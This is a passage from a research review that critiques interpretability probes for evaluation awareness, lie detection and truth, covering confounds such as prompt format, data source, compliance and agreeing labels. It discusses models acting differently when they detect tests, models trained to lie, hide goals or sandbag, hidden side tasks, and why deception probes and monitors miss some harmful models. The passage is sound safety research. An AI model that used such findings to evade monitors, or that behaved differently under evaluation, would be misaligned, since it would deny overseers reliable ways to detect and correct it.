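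Other small models also seem to rely on format. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models why they thought a prompt was a test. Formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons from models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, and about 60% from models near 12 billion. Stated reasons may not be the real ones, but editing test-like wording out of 200 prompts also changed the models' classifications 48% of the time on average. Format is part of how these models recognize a test, but Devbunova's result still rules out the claim that the standard probe detects an evaluation regardless of how the prompt looks.

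### What the repaired probe may have learned

Devbunova concludes that crossed training lets a probe learn the underlying context. But all the deployment text comes from ShareGPT and all the evaluation text comes from other datasets, so the design separates context from format but not from source. Label and source coincide much as they do in harmful-prompt data. The prompts are also split randomly into training and test sets, so the same sources appear in both.

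The repaired probe could get its scores without representing context. Among benchmark-format prompts, it would only have to distinguish DeepSeek's rewrites from original questions. Among free-form prompts, it would have to distinguish MuTual from ShareGPT, and length could help because MuTual's opening lines are shorter and were not length-matched.

The probe's 100% accuracy on free-form test items is suspicious. The opening line of a dialogue, without the rest of the dialogue or the question about it, contains little to show that it comes from a test. A probe that classifies every such line correctly is more likely to be responding to features of MuTual dialogues than to signs of evaluation.

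Another of Devbunova's results fits this explanation. She ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which are also evaluation datasets, and neither probe classified any of them as an evaluation. She takes this as a warning against using such probes as general safety monitors. The result also shows that the repaired probe failed completely on held-out sources. This isn't decisive, because a harmful request could equally come from a real user, and a different threshold might have caught some of the prompts.

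A transcript's source affects measurements of evaluation awareness. In EvalDetectBench, Li and colleagues had six models judge real-use transcripts generated by the same six models. On average, the judges misclassified 41% of Claude Opus transcripts and 60% of Gemini transcripts as evaluations. The model that wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variance, mostly because of the model's style rather than the users' tasks. The study used models' answers, not probe scores, but a probe could pick up the same differences.

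Testing the repaired probe on held-out sources would show whether it depends on ShareGPT and MuTual. The test set would need evaluation and deployment text from new datasets, each in both formats, and the same model would have to rewrite text in all four combinations so that its style does not reveal the label. An AUROC of about 0.5 would suggest that the probe had learned to recognize the original sources, while a high AUROC would rule them out as the explanation.

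A stricter test would also vary source and context independently, for example by using benchmark questions that real users had pasted into a chat. This is difficult because the same text can belong to either class, and then only its context can show whether it is a test. WildBench, for example, is a benchmark made from real users' requests, and Li and colleagues use it as deployment data.

### Matched pairs

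Matched pairs keep the task the same and change only the framing around it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a direction from 16 such pairs. In one prompt of each pair, they told the model it was talking to a real user, and in the other, that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The format and source of the task are the same within each pair, so neither can enter the direction.

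Heidari and colleagues then used the direction to separate MASK, an honesty benchmark, from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in all six models. They acknowledge that the two test sets differ in topic, style and length, but argue that surface features are unlikely to dominate the direction because it came from matched pairs. Even so, a direction built from matched pairs can still respond to surface differences between the test sets. Noël's random directions also came from matched pairs, and they scored well because the test classes were very different.

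The wording of the framing is another possible cue. Noël paired each of six evaluation framings with each of six deployment framings around identical tasks. Directions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 when built from the same framings but different tasks, and only 0.37 when built from different framings. The choice of framing also changed whether larger models appeared more aware. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, scores rose with size for 21 of the 36 combinations and fell for 15.

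Nayan and colleagues report stronger evidence for a signal that does not depend on format. They trained a probe on SAD prompts and tested it on rewritten versions of held-out SAD prompts. Its AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher, even though the rewrites cut Gemma 2 9B's own accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. They conclude that rewriting changes the model's answer but not its internal representation. However, word counts separate the original prompts almost perfectly, and a rewrite that keeps the meaning also keeps differences in subject matter. A word-count baseline on the rewritten prompts would show how much of the surface cue remained. Nayan and colleagues also tested the models' answers, but not probes, on Devbunova's crossed data, where the best AUROC in 32 runs was 0.622.

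Changing the activations gives more direct evidence that models use something related to these directions. Nayan and colleagues pushed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along an evaluation-awareness direction at three layers. This changed the success rate of harmful requests from HarmBench by 7.5 percentage points, while random directions had no such effect. The model became less safe when pushed toward "evaluation" and safer when pushed toward "deployment". The experiment does not show whether the direction represents being tested or only what a test prompt looks like.

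## Lie detectors tested where truth and compliance conflict

In lie-detection data, as in the evaluation-awareness data, some feature of the prompt often matches the label throughout. Researchers usually collect lies by telling a model to lie. For example, *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) had models argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and its best probe separated the two kinds of argument with over 90% accuracy. The paper cautions that this method may not capture true deception. A probe with that accuracy could be responding to the instruction, to the falsehood, or to a conflict between what the model says and what it believes. Most of this research defines a lie by that conflict alone.

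### Fifteen characters with false beliefs

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight earlier probing approaches on models playing characters with false beliefs. System prompts (instructions that come before the conversation) set up 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each character has about 100 yes/no questions on which its views conflict with the facts. For example, the conspiracy theorist has to say whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set.

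Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answered every question twice, once as the character and once as a helpful assistant. A language model and then the first author checked the answers, which left 1,486 questions and 8,916 responses. The responses are on-policy, meaning the model under test wrote them. This matters because differences between models can give a detector cues unrelated to lying. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues report in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* that a text-based sandbagging detector had learned to tell models apart, so its recall fell from 89% on data from a mix of models to 2% when they controlled for the model.

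In the first version of the persona data, however, the system prompt alone predicts the label. Every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a character's prompt, so a rule that looks for the words "helpful assistant" has an AUROC of 1.000. Most of the earlier probes scored lower on Llama, between 0.86 and 0.94.

### The same prompt for both answers

To fix this, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the character's prompt. The claim that the landing was staged and the assistant's statement that it was real now both appear as replies from the conspiracy theorist. They also computed the AUROC separately for each character and averaged the results, so the system prompt can't help a probe.

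The table shows AUROCs on Llama. (It has nine earlier probes because one approach comes in two versions. The last three columns belong to tests described below.)

| Probe | Training contrast | Original prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, plain text | True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Facts, chat | The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
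| Instructions, regression | Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions, PCA | Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play | Characters with reasons to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Did-You-Lie | Honest answers and instructed lies, with a follow-up question | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
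| DolusChat | Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | "Yes" and "no" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | "Yes" and "no" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | Facts in chat, plus answers that disobey an instruction | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The regression probe trained on honesty instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The Did-You-Lie probe, developed in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), fell from 0.901 to 0.328. It reads the activations at the model's answer when the model is asked whether it just lied.

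The DolusChat probe and the chat version of the facts probe barely changed. In the training data for both, true and false replies follow the same kind of prompt, so the probes could not learn the system prompt as a cue. This doesn't fully explain their stability, because DolusChat also stayed stable on both Gemma models, while the facts probe fell from 0.672 to 0.215 on Gemma 4.

The shared prompt removes one cue but reverses two others, likelihood and compliance. The model wrote the false answer under the character's prompt, so that answer is now usually the more likely reply, and it also follows the instruction to play the character. A score below 0.5 therefore suggests that the detector responds more strongly to something other than truth.

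Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether scores fell simply because answers were inserted under a prompt that hadn't produced them. When they put both answers under the assistant prompt, Did-You-Lie scored 0.991 and the regression probe 0.819, so insertion alone can't be the cause. However, the PCA probe scored only 0.602 there, compared with 0.824 under the characters' prompts. If compliance were its main problem, it should have scored higher under the assistant prompt.

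### Reversing one cue at a time

Von Klinski and colleagues built three counter-correlated tests to find out which cues the probes follow. In each test, the suspected cue accompanies the false answer.

| Test | Example | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | A quiz that rewards wrong answers asks whether 11 is prime, after 16 rounds with 14 wrong answers | Yes | No |
| Persona belief | The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so | 42 | 13 |
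| Compliance | The answer to 7 + 6 has to be in square brackets | (13) | [11] |

Eight of the nine earlier probes had an AUROC below 0.5 on the compliance test with Llama, and several came close to zero. A probe with an AUROC of 0.032 scores a true answer above a false one in only 3.2% of pairs, so it separates the two groups almost perfectly but in the wrong order. With 200 answers of each kind, chance would rarely move the AUROC more than 0.06 from 0.5 if the items were independent. The same probe could look excellent on ordinary data, where true answers usually comply with the request too.

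The other two tests are harder to interpret. In the likelihood test, the prompt states the correct answer before the model replies, so a probe could pass by detecting that the reply matches a word in the prompt. The persona-belief items are so similar that almost any direction in activation space may separate them, either correctly or in reverse. The probe built from "Are you a helpful AI?" scored 1.000 on Llama and 0.001 on Gemma 4. Random directions would be a useful baseline, as they were for evaluation awareness.

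It is also unclear how much these cues explain the drops in score under the shared persona. Of the earlier probes on Llama, DolusChat has the lowest compliance score and the highest shared-persona score. Across all nine probes, the rank correlation between the two scores is about −0.18. Nine probes are too few for a precise estimate, but a strong link should have been visible.

### The new probe and a cue that nobody listed

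Von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own probe on the simple facts used for the earlier probes, plus questions where the system prompt requires the wrong answer. For example, the prompt tells the model always to say no, and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both replies and label "yes" as honest. Given that prompt, the models put over 99% of the probability on "no" when choosing between the two, so the true reply on these items is neither compliant nor likely.

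The new probe scored between 0.988 and 1.000 on the three tests across all three models. The likelihood and compliance scores are weak evidence because the researchers had put examples of the same conflicts into the probe's training data. As von Klinski and colleagues more or less acknowledge, a high score there mostly confirms that the training worked. It can't show how the probe handles a cue they didn't think of. The persona-belief test is a little more independent, since none of the added training questions involve a character's beliefs.

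The shared-persona scores are better evidence, at 0.976 on Llama, 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4, although that test reverses the same two cues. The detectors did worst on fictional characters. The AUROC for the British wizard on Gemma 3 was only 0.693, perhaps because facts about well-documented fictional worlds are hard to separate from facts about the real one.

Much of the improvement in the shared-persona score is unrelated to compliance. Von Klinski and colleagues started with the plain-text facts probe on Llama and first changed only where it reads the activations, from the last token of the statement to the marker that ends the reply. This raised the shared-persona score from 0.607 to 0.898, while the compliance score stayed very low, at 0.164. Putting the statements into chat format made little difference to the shared-persona score. Adding the disobedient answers then raised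 it from 0.885 to 0.975 and the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000.

Did-You-Lie on Gemma 4 shows most clearly that a detector can pass all three tests and still fail elsewhere. It scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance, but only 0.171 under the shared persona. Some other cue must outweigh truth there, and von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably more confounders to find. One candidate is whether a reply fits the character the model is playing. The Nora test might miss this because its prompt describes what Nora thinks without asking the model to speak for her.

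A probe can also fail the tests but do well on the personas. On Gemma 4, the "helpful AI" probe scored 0.257 on the likelihood test and 0.001 on the persona belief test, but 0.916 under the shared persona.

### Whose belief makes it a lie

The 0.171 might not be an error. For someone who believes the Moon landing was staged, saying it was real is a lie, so a probe that tracked the character's beliefs would reverse the labels. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie relative to the model's beliefs in its default role as an assistant, because users see the same falsehood whatever the internal reason for it. This definition is reasonable for a monitor, but if the model's beliefs change with the character, the labels don't record lying in the usual sense.

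To establish the default belief, each question was asked five times under the assistant prompt, with random sampling. Questions were discarded if the assistant's answer didn't match the facts. This shows that the assistant's answer is stable, but it doesn't show what the model believes while it plays a character. A lie-detection competition described in EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* also asked questions repeatedly without pressure to lie.

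Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, show how often labels of this kind can be wrong. In 12 settings, they asked models questions neutrally and then again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a candidate lie. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidates with full information, about 25% of the labels changed. One cause was random variation. Adding a user's opinion to a question sometimes changes the answer in either direction, but the researchers had originally labeled every change toward the opinion as sycophancy.

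Hopkins and colleagues had hoped that on-policy lies would produce detectors that generalize. After they fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether the models had lied, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lies in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. Even with on-policy data, the prompt can reveal the label. In one of their chess examples, the honest model's prompt describes a strong player, while the lying model's prompt includes a threat to delete the model if it plays too well. They suggest that their detectors learned the surface form of each setting.

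Cooney and colleagues found signs of wrong labels in Liars' Bench, a widely used set of tests for lie detectors. One part uses multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. It counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers correctly when the question has a harmless framing. A model trained not to refuse disagreed with the answer key for 34% of the responses labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled honest. If each of these disagreements meant that the label should be reversed, a perfect lie detector would have a balanced accuracy of only

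$$\frac{0.66 + 0.87}{2} = 0.765.$$

That is a rough guide, since the checking model also makes mistakes and an error in the answer key doesn't always reverse the label. Shuffling the labels or testing on a held-out source would not reveal errors in the answer key, because both checks treat the original labels as correct.

Labels are even less certain for model organisms, which are models trained to have a hidden behavior. A model trained to deny a secret may have learned only to produce the denial. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

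The researchers therefore trained 13 new models that reason in text before they answer. One type believes that the user is female, says so in its reasoning and denies it in its reply. To test whether the belief carries over to new tasks, the researchers made requests such as a French translation in which the verb endings depend on the speaker's gender. The models showed the trained belief in 60% of cases when built on one base model and 78% when built on another.

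Cooney and colleagues point out that this method is circular. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so the test set can contain only lies that some method already detects. They kept responses whose reasoning revealed the belief, and the best detector, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, was a language model that read the reasoning.

The other detectors did much worse on these models than on prompted lies. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65 for Did-You-Lie and from 0.85 to 0.52 for a version of the regression probe. Both had an AUROC of 0.75, so the regression probe ranked the responses as well as Did-You-Lie but had a badly placed threshold. The probe's threshold had already caused problems in a role-play test, where its developers reported that it caught 96% of lies, but Cooney and colleagues got 73.2% when they set the threshold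 as the original paper describes.

### Harmful behavior without a lie

A model can also behave harmfully without lying. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) describes training two versions of small language models to be hostile to users who raised a certain topic. One version learned only the hostile replies, while the other also learned reasoning that presented the hostility as good for the user. The two versions behaved almost identically, but deception probes flagged the first over 95% of the time and mostly missed the second. Haralambiev argues that a model that regards its behavior as right has no internal conflict for a probe to detect.

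The contrast between the two versions is less clear than these figures suggest. In one test on Mistral 7B, a probe at the middle layers flagged the first version 100% of the time, but it also flagged the unmodified model 83% of the time, more often than the second version (67%). At the late layers, it flagged the second version slightly more often than the unmodified model (60% versus 48%). Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can detect certain cryptographically complex triggers, but it is only a conjecture that ordinary training produces anything like them.

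Under the usual definition, the probe hasn't made a mistake here, because the model isn't lying. The mistake would be to treat a good score on lies as evidence that a probe detects harmful aims. If a share $q$ of harmful cases involves no lie, and a probe catches a share $r_1$ of the lies and $r_0$ of the rest, its overall recall is

$$(1-q)\,r_1 + q\,r_0.$$

With $r_1 = 0.95$, $r_0 = 0.05$ and $q = 0.5$, the probe misses half of the harmful cases. On a test set that contains only lies, its recall would be 95%. Every label in that set could be correct and every check on it could pass, because the set includes no harmful cases that aren't lies for a check to examine.

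### How the FIBS probes fare on these checks

The strongest evidence for probes came in October 2026, when Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues published *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, each labeled by whether the final reply contains a statement that the model should know is false. The evidence against the statement is usually in the transcript itself, which makes the labels easier to verify. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

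The probes were tested on agents that did a user's task and, in some runs, a hidden side task as well. In the SHADE-Arena test environment, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language-model monitor that read only the agents' actions. In BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The gap was wider at a false alarm rate of 1%. On the agent Qwen3.5-397B, one probe's detection rate for steps after the side task began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than a Kimi K3 monitor's.

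The training data counter several cues that misled earlier probes. Many transcripts contain an honest or dishonest answer, followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and an honest or dishonest reply. All four combinations occur, so neither the first answer nor a final "yes" reveals the label. Hollinsworth and colleagues also controlled for length and number of messages. Where a model had written its own lies, they added text from other sources so that a probe couldn't use authorship as a shortcut.

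The agent tests also control for probes that respond only to the side-task instruction. In runs with a side task, the steps before it begins count as negatives, so such a probe would flag them too and lose points. Position could still help a probe, since the positive steps always come later in a run, although runs without a side task supply some late negatives. The comparison with monitors favors the probes in one respect, because the monitors couldn't see the agent's system prompt, while the probes read activations that could reflect its instructions. If an agent developed a harmful aim by itself, its activations would have no such instruction to reflect.

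Truth and compliance conflict less directly in the main evaluations than in the shared-persona data. The closest evaluation uses 90 political questions on which models from Chinese developers often repeat official positions, so training probably encouraged the false answer. All the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. But another language model assigned the labels by reading the answers, and Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the clearest cases. Official phrasing alone might be enough to separate true from false answers in those cases, and a word-count baseline would show whether it is.

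Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested seven of the model organisms from Cooney and colleagues and a new one of their own. In one comparison, two organisms made the same denial, which was a lie from one and honest from the other. The AUROC was 0.995, which no cue in the text can explain. The label coincides with the model's identity in that comparison, but they also compared true and false denials within each organism. There the AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight.

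However, comparing the probabilities that the model itself gave to admitting and denying a lie worked just as well as the probes, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908. The scores may therefore be higher than in the earlier study partly because the selected denials were easier or the follow-up question was better.

Where the probes failed, it is again unclear what the model believed. The AUROC was 0.63 for a model trained to underperform in mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has the hidden goal when asked about it, and they report in support that the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the behavior. They may be right, but they had kept only false denials that a monitor reading the model's reasoning had flagged as lies, so the reasoning presumably gave some sign of the belief. If a low score counts as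 evidence that the model had no belief to hide, the test can no longer show that the probe missed a lie.

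## Truth probes trained where two labels always agree

Von Klinski and colleagues could tell that lie detectors tracked compliance because some of their test items required a false answer. A truth probe trained only on honest behavior has no such items in its training data, so the true answer is always the one the model is supposed to give. Dylan Jayabahu studied this situation in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (September 2026), using a small game in which the two labels agree on some trials and disagree on others.

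### A secret bit, an ally and a rival

On each trial, the system prompt states a secret bit. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a single letter whose meaning changes from trial to trial.

In one trial, the system prompt sets an "access flag" to 1, and the user asks for its value, with K standing for 1 and L for 0. The ally and rival versions differ by one word.

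| Label | Ally version | Rival version |
|---|---|---|
| Truth (the secret bit) | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Letter for the prescribed answer | K | L |

The prescribed answer comes from the rules of the game, whatever the model actually says. (If the model plays perfectly, its actual answer matches the prescribed one on every trial, and the game can't separate those two.)

Jayabahu used two kinds of models as players. Reward-trained models earned points for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals, while instructed models had a system prompt with instructions to deceive rivals. Linear probes read the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

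### One probe with two names

Suppose that a researcher trains a probe on ally trials only. Write $x_i$ for the activations on trial $i$, $t_i$ for the truth and $a_i$ for the prescribed answer. Training a truth probe means finding the weights $w$ that minimize

$$\sum_i \ell(w, x_i, t_i) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $\ell$ penalizes wrong predictions and the last term keeps the weights small. On ally trials $t_i = a_i$ for every $i$, so replacing $t_i$ with $a_i$ changes nothing in this sum. The "truth probe" and the "prescribed-answer probe" are therefore one probe, with the same weights and the same scores.

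On rival trials, $a_i = 1 - t_i$. Every trial that is positive under one label is negative under the other, so a pair of trials that the probe ranks correctly for one label is ranked incorrectly for the other. With ties counted as one half,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1.$$

Four rival trials with made-up scores show how this works:

| Trial | Truth | Prescribed answer | Probe score |
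|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

With truth as the label, A and B are the positives. The positive trial scores higher in only one of the four pairs, B against C, so the AUROC is 0.25. With the prescribed answer as the label, C and D are the positives, and they score higher in the other three pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Jayabahu compared the two AUROCs at 751 combinations of run and layer, and their sum never differed from 1 by more than a rounding error. Because the two labels are opposite on these trials, the AUROCs must sum to 1, so this result only confirms that the code works.

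The same reasoning covers every check that a researcher can run on ally trials alone. Let $V(X, y)$ be the outcome of any such check, where $X$ contains the inputs and activations and $y$ is the list of labels. The lists $t$ and $a$ are identical, so

$$V(X, t) = V(X, a).$$

A random split gives the same held-out accuracy for both labels. Shuffling $t$ produces the same lists as shuffling $a$, so the p-value is also the same. A trivial baseline that predicts one label predicts the other equally well. A new random seed might produce a different probe, but its scores on ally trials will still fit both labels equally well. Collecting more ally trials or holding out a whole set of ally prompts doesn't help, because the labels agree there too. Only trials where the labels differ can distinguish a probe that tracks $t$ from one that tracks $a$.

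A probe trained on allies may still work on rivals. It could track the truth, the prescribed answer or a mixture of the two, depending on the activations and the training method.

### What the probes did on rival trials

The main experiment used Gemma 2 9B, reward-trained until it lied on every rival trial. Across three training runs, the ally-trained probe averaged an AUROC of 0.006 at the final layer when scored against the truth on rival trials. A mixed probe, trained on ally and rival trials with the truth as the label, scored 1.000 in all three runs. The table also includes some of the other models.

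| Model | Lies to rivals | Ally-trained probe | Mixed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

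An AUROC of 0.006 shows that information about truth is present in Gemma, because reversing the probe's scores would give 0.994. Someone who saw only the 0.006 might wrongly conclude that reward training had taught Gemma to hide the truth or to stop representing it.

A reversed probe would get the ally trials wrong, so reversing the probe is only a partial fix. The truth equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the role can express that. To be right for both roles, the mixed probe must have used something else in the activations. In four reward-trained models, its direction at the final layer had a cosine similarity of only 0.53 to 0.59 with the ally-trained probe's. However, Jayabahu did not keep the mixed probes' scores on held-out ally trials, so they are probably right for both roles, but this is unconfirmed.

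The mixed probe also had about 700 training examples, compared with about 350 for the ally-trained probe, and no run used equal amounts. This difference probably matters little for the main result, because too little data would normally push a probe toward 0.5, not 0.006, and additional ally trials would have had the same ambiguous labels. A more serious drawback is that mixed training requires deceptive examples with known answers, which a developer who hasn't yet caught a model lying doesn't have.

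The reversal appears only in the later layers. In one of the Gemma runs, the ally-trained probe's score on rival trials fell from 0.354 at layer 26 of 42 to 0.008 at layer 27. In every plotted model whose final-layer probe reversed, an ally-trained probe at some earlier layer scored 1.000 on rival trials. A researcher who used an earlier layer might have gotten a good truth probe without knowing why.

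### Models whose probes did not reverse

The last two models in the table gave false answers about half the time because each always gave the same answer, not because they sometimes chose to lie. The Llama model told every rival that the bit was 1, and the Mistral model always said it was 0. Since the bit is 1 about half the time, either answer is false about half the time. Splitting the lying rate by the true bit reveals this pattern. The check on letters missed it because the code changes on every trial, so a model that always reports the same bit still produces a balanced mix of letters.

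Their scores may be higher because the ally-trained probe mostly detects the answer the model is about to give. When that answer is constant, this signal is the same on every rival trial and can't affect the ranking, so any remaining trace of the true bit would determine the ranking. Scoring the probe against both the prescribed and the actual answers on trials where the model breaks the rules would help test this, but Jayabahu does not report that comparison.

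Neither the rate of lying nor the model's confidence in its answers to rivals predicted which probes reversed. An instructed Mistral model lied on every rival trial and its probe still scored 0.970, although this model also told allies the truth only 53% of the time. In these runs, every recorded model that was honest with allies at least 98% of the time and lied to rivals at least 99% of the time had a reversed final-layer probe, with an AUROC of 0.056 or less. The instructed Gemma model shows that a probe can reverse without such consistent lying.

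Reward training does not seem to be the cause either. Jayabahu compared eight pairs of reward-trained and instructed models from families other than Llama, all of which played perfectly, and every probe scored 0.000. Reward training had first looked like the cause because of a result with Llama models. In a version of the game without the letter code, ally-trained probes scored 0.000 on a reward-trained Llama and at least 0.985 on an instructed one. But the instructed Llama also played less well, lying to rivals only 73.5% of the time and being less reliable with allies.

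### Two perfect probes that disagree

A further experiment shows that the ambiguity arises in practice. Jayabahu gave an instructed Llama 3.1 8B 15 versions of the directive to deceive rivals, ranging from a hint that revealing the value might be unwise to a demand to lie every time, without changing the model's weights. Jayabahu refitted one set of probes, training a new probe for each directive on that directive's ally trials. For comparison, a single frozen probe was trained on the ally trials of one reference directive and applied unchanged to the other 14.

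On rival trials, the refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe's ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. The refitted probes' low scores make it look as if some prompts reversed the model's representation of truth. For the most forceful directive, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials, but both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, so no validation on ally trials could have shown which probe to trust.

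Differences in behavior don't explain the spread in the refitted probes' AUROCs. In twelve pairs of directives, the two directives produced lying rates within five percentage points of each other. The refitted probes' AUROCs still differed by a median of 0.335 within these pairs, compared with 0.025 for the frozen probe in the ten pairs where a comparison was possible.

This experiment does not establish that freezing a probe solves the problem. The reference directive happened to yield a probe that followed the truth (a refitted AUROC of 0.998), and nobody tried freezing the probe that scored 0.080. The experiment also left out the letter code, so the digit the model was about to output was a third label that agreed with the truth on every ally trial. In another test, a frozen mixed probe fell to 0.282 on a new task, where refitted probes reached 1.000. Reporting both frozen and refitted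 scores makes it easier to tell a change in the model from a change in the probe, because the frozen score shows whether one fixed direction still works and the refitted score shows whether the information is available to a new probe.

### What the mixed probe reads

The system prompt states the secret bit, so the mixed probe could be reading a stored copy of the prompt. In the reward-trained Gemma model, the bit was already perfectly readable at layer 4. Jayabahu therefore built a version in which the model has to work out the bit. The prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. Other trials reverse the rule or the quantities, so neither alone determines the bit.

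On this task, a mixed probe on an instructed Gemma model stayed near chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. The delay is evidence against simple copying. But this model lied to rivals only 54.5% of the time and answered allies correctly only 73.3% of the time. Three attempts to reward-train a model on this version failed, so a consistent, reward-trained liar that must infer the bit remains untested.

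A model may also not use a bit that a probe can read when it decides how to answer. When Jayabahu pushed the reward-trained Gemma model's activations along the mixed probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful. In the instructed Gemma model, the ally-trained direction affected answers much more than the mixed direction did, even though the mixed probe measured truth better. Among rival trials where the bit was 1, pushing along the ally-trained direction moved the share of truthful answers between 16% and 93%, compared with 37% and 52% for the mixed direction. Deleting a direction did not show whether the model used the bit, because a new probe could still recover it from the remaining activations.

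### Labels that agree most of the time

Agreement between two labels is often high without being complete. Many deception probes train on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, and the label records which instruction was present. If both instructions are equally common, that label matches actual lying on a share of trials equal to

$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\right],$$

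where each $d$ is the rate at which the model lies under that instruction, counting only trials on which the deceptive instruction calls for a lie. One Llama model lied 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the labels agreed on 78.5% of trials. A Gemma model obeyed both instructions perfectly, so the agreement was 100% and its data couldn't separate the two labels.

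This calculation needs no probe and shows how much data a test would require. If the labels agree on 95% of trials, a researcher needs about 500 trials to expect 25 disagreements. When Jayabahu ran this kind of test on Gemma, using only trials with the deceptive instruction, two of the five instruction wordings produced enough obedient and disobedient cases. The probes for those two wordings ranked actual lies in opposite directions, with AUROCs of 0.607 and 0.080.

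Two labels can also almost always agree when the model isn't told to lie. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separates whether a model's answer is correct from whether the model believes it is. Four models answered mathematics and film questions several times each. Lu kept one right and one wrong answer per question and asked the model whether each was correct. The useful cases are those where the two labels conflict, such as when a model answers 197 for 14 × 14 and then says that is correct, or gives a right answer and then says it is wrong.

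A direction built from correct minus incorrect answers should rank the right answers a model rejected above the wrong answers it endorsed. Lu tested this across subjects in four models, building the direction on one subject and testing it on the other, both ways. In all eight tests, the direction ranked the endorsed wrong answers higher, matching the model's own judgment. Lu then estimated separate directions for correctness and self-judgment. In every test, the self-judgment direction transferred to the other subject and the correctness direction scored below chance. A probe that transfers to a new subject is therefore not necessarily measuring correctness.

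A probe can read only what the activations contain, and when a model firmly believes a wrong answer, they may contain no trace of the right one. A probe that tracks the model's judgment would still be useful wherever that judgment is good, but it would miss confident mistakes, the mistakes users most need to catch. Lu kept only confident judgments on questions the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, so the results don't show how common these conflicts are in ordinary use.

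### Searching for truth without labels

Researchers met an earlier form of this problem when they tried to find truth without any labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search. The method answers each question with both "yes" and "no" and trains a probe to give each version a probability of being true. The two probabilities should add up to one, and one of them should be close to zero. The loss for a question is

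$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2,$$

where $x^+$ is the "yes" version and $x^-$ the "no" version. The hope was that few features other than truth would satisfy these conditions.

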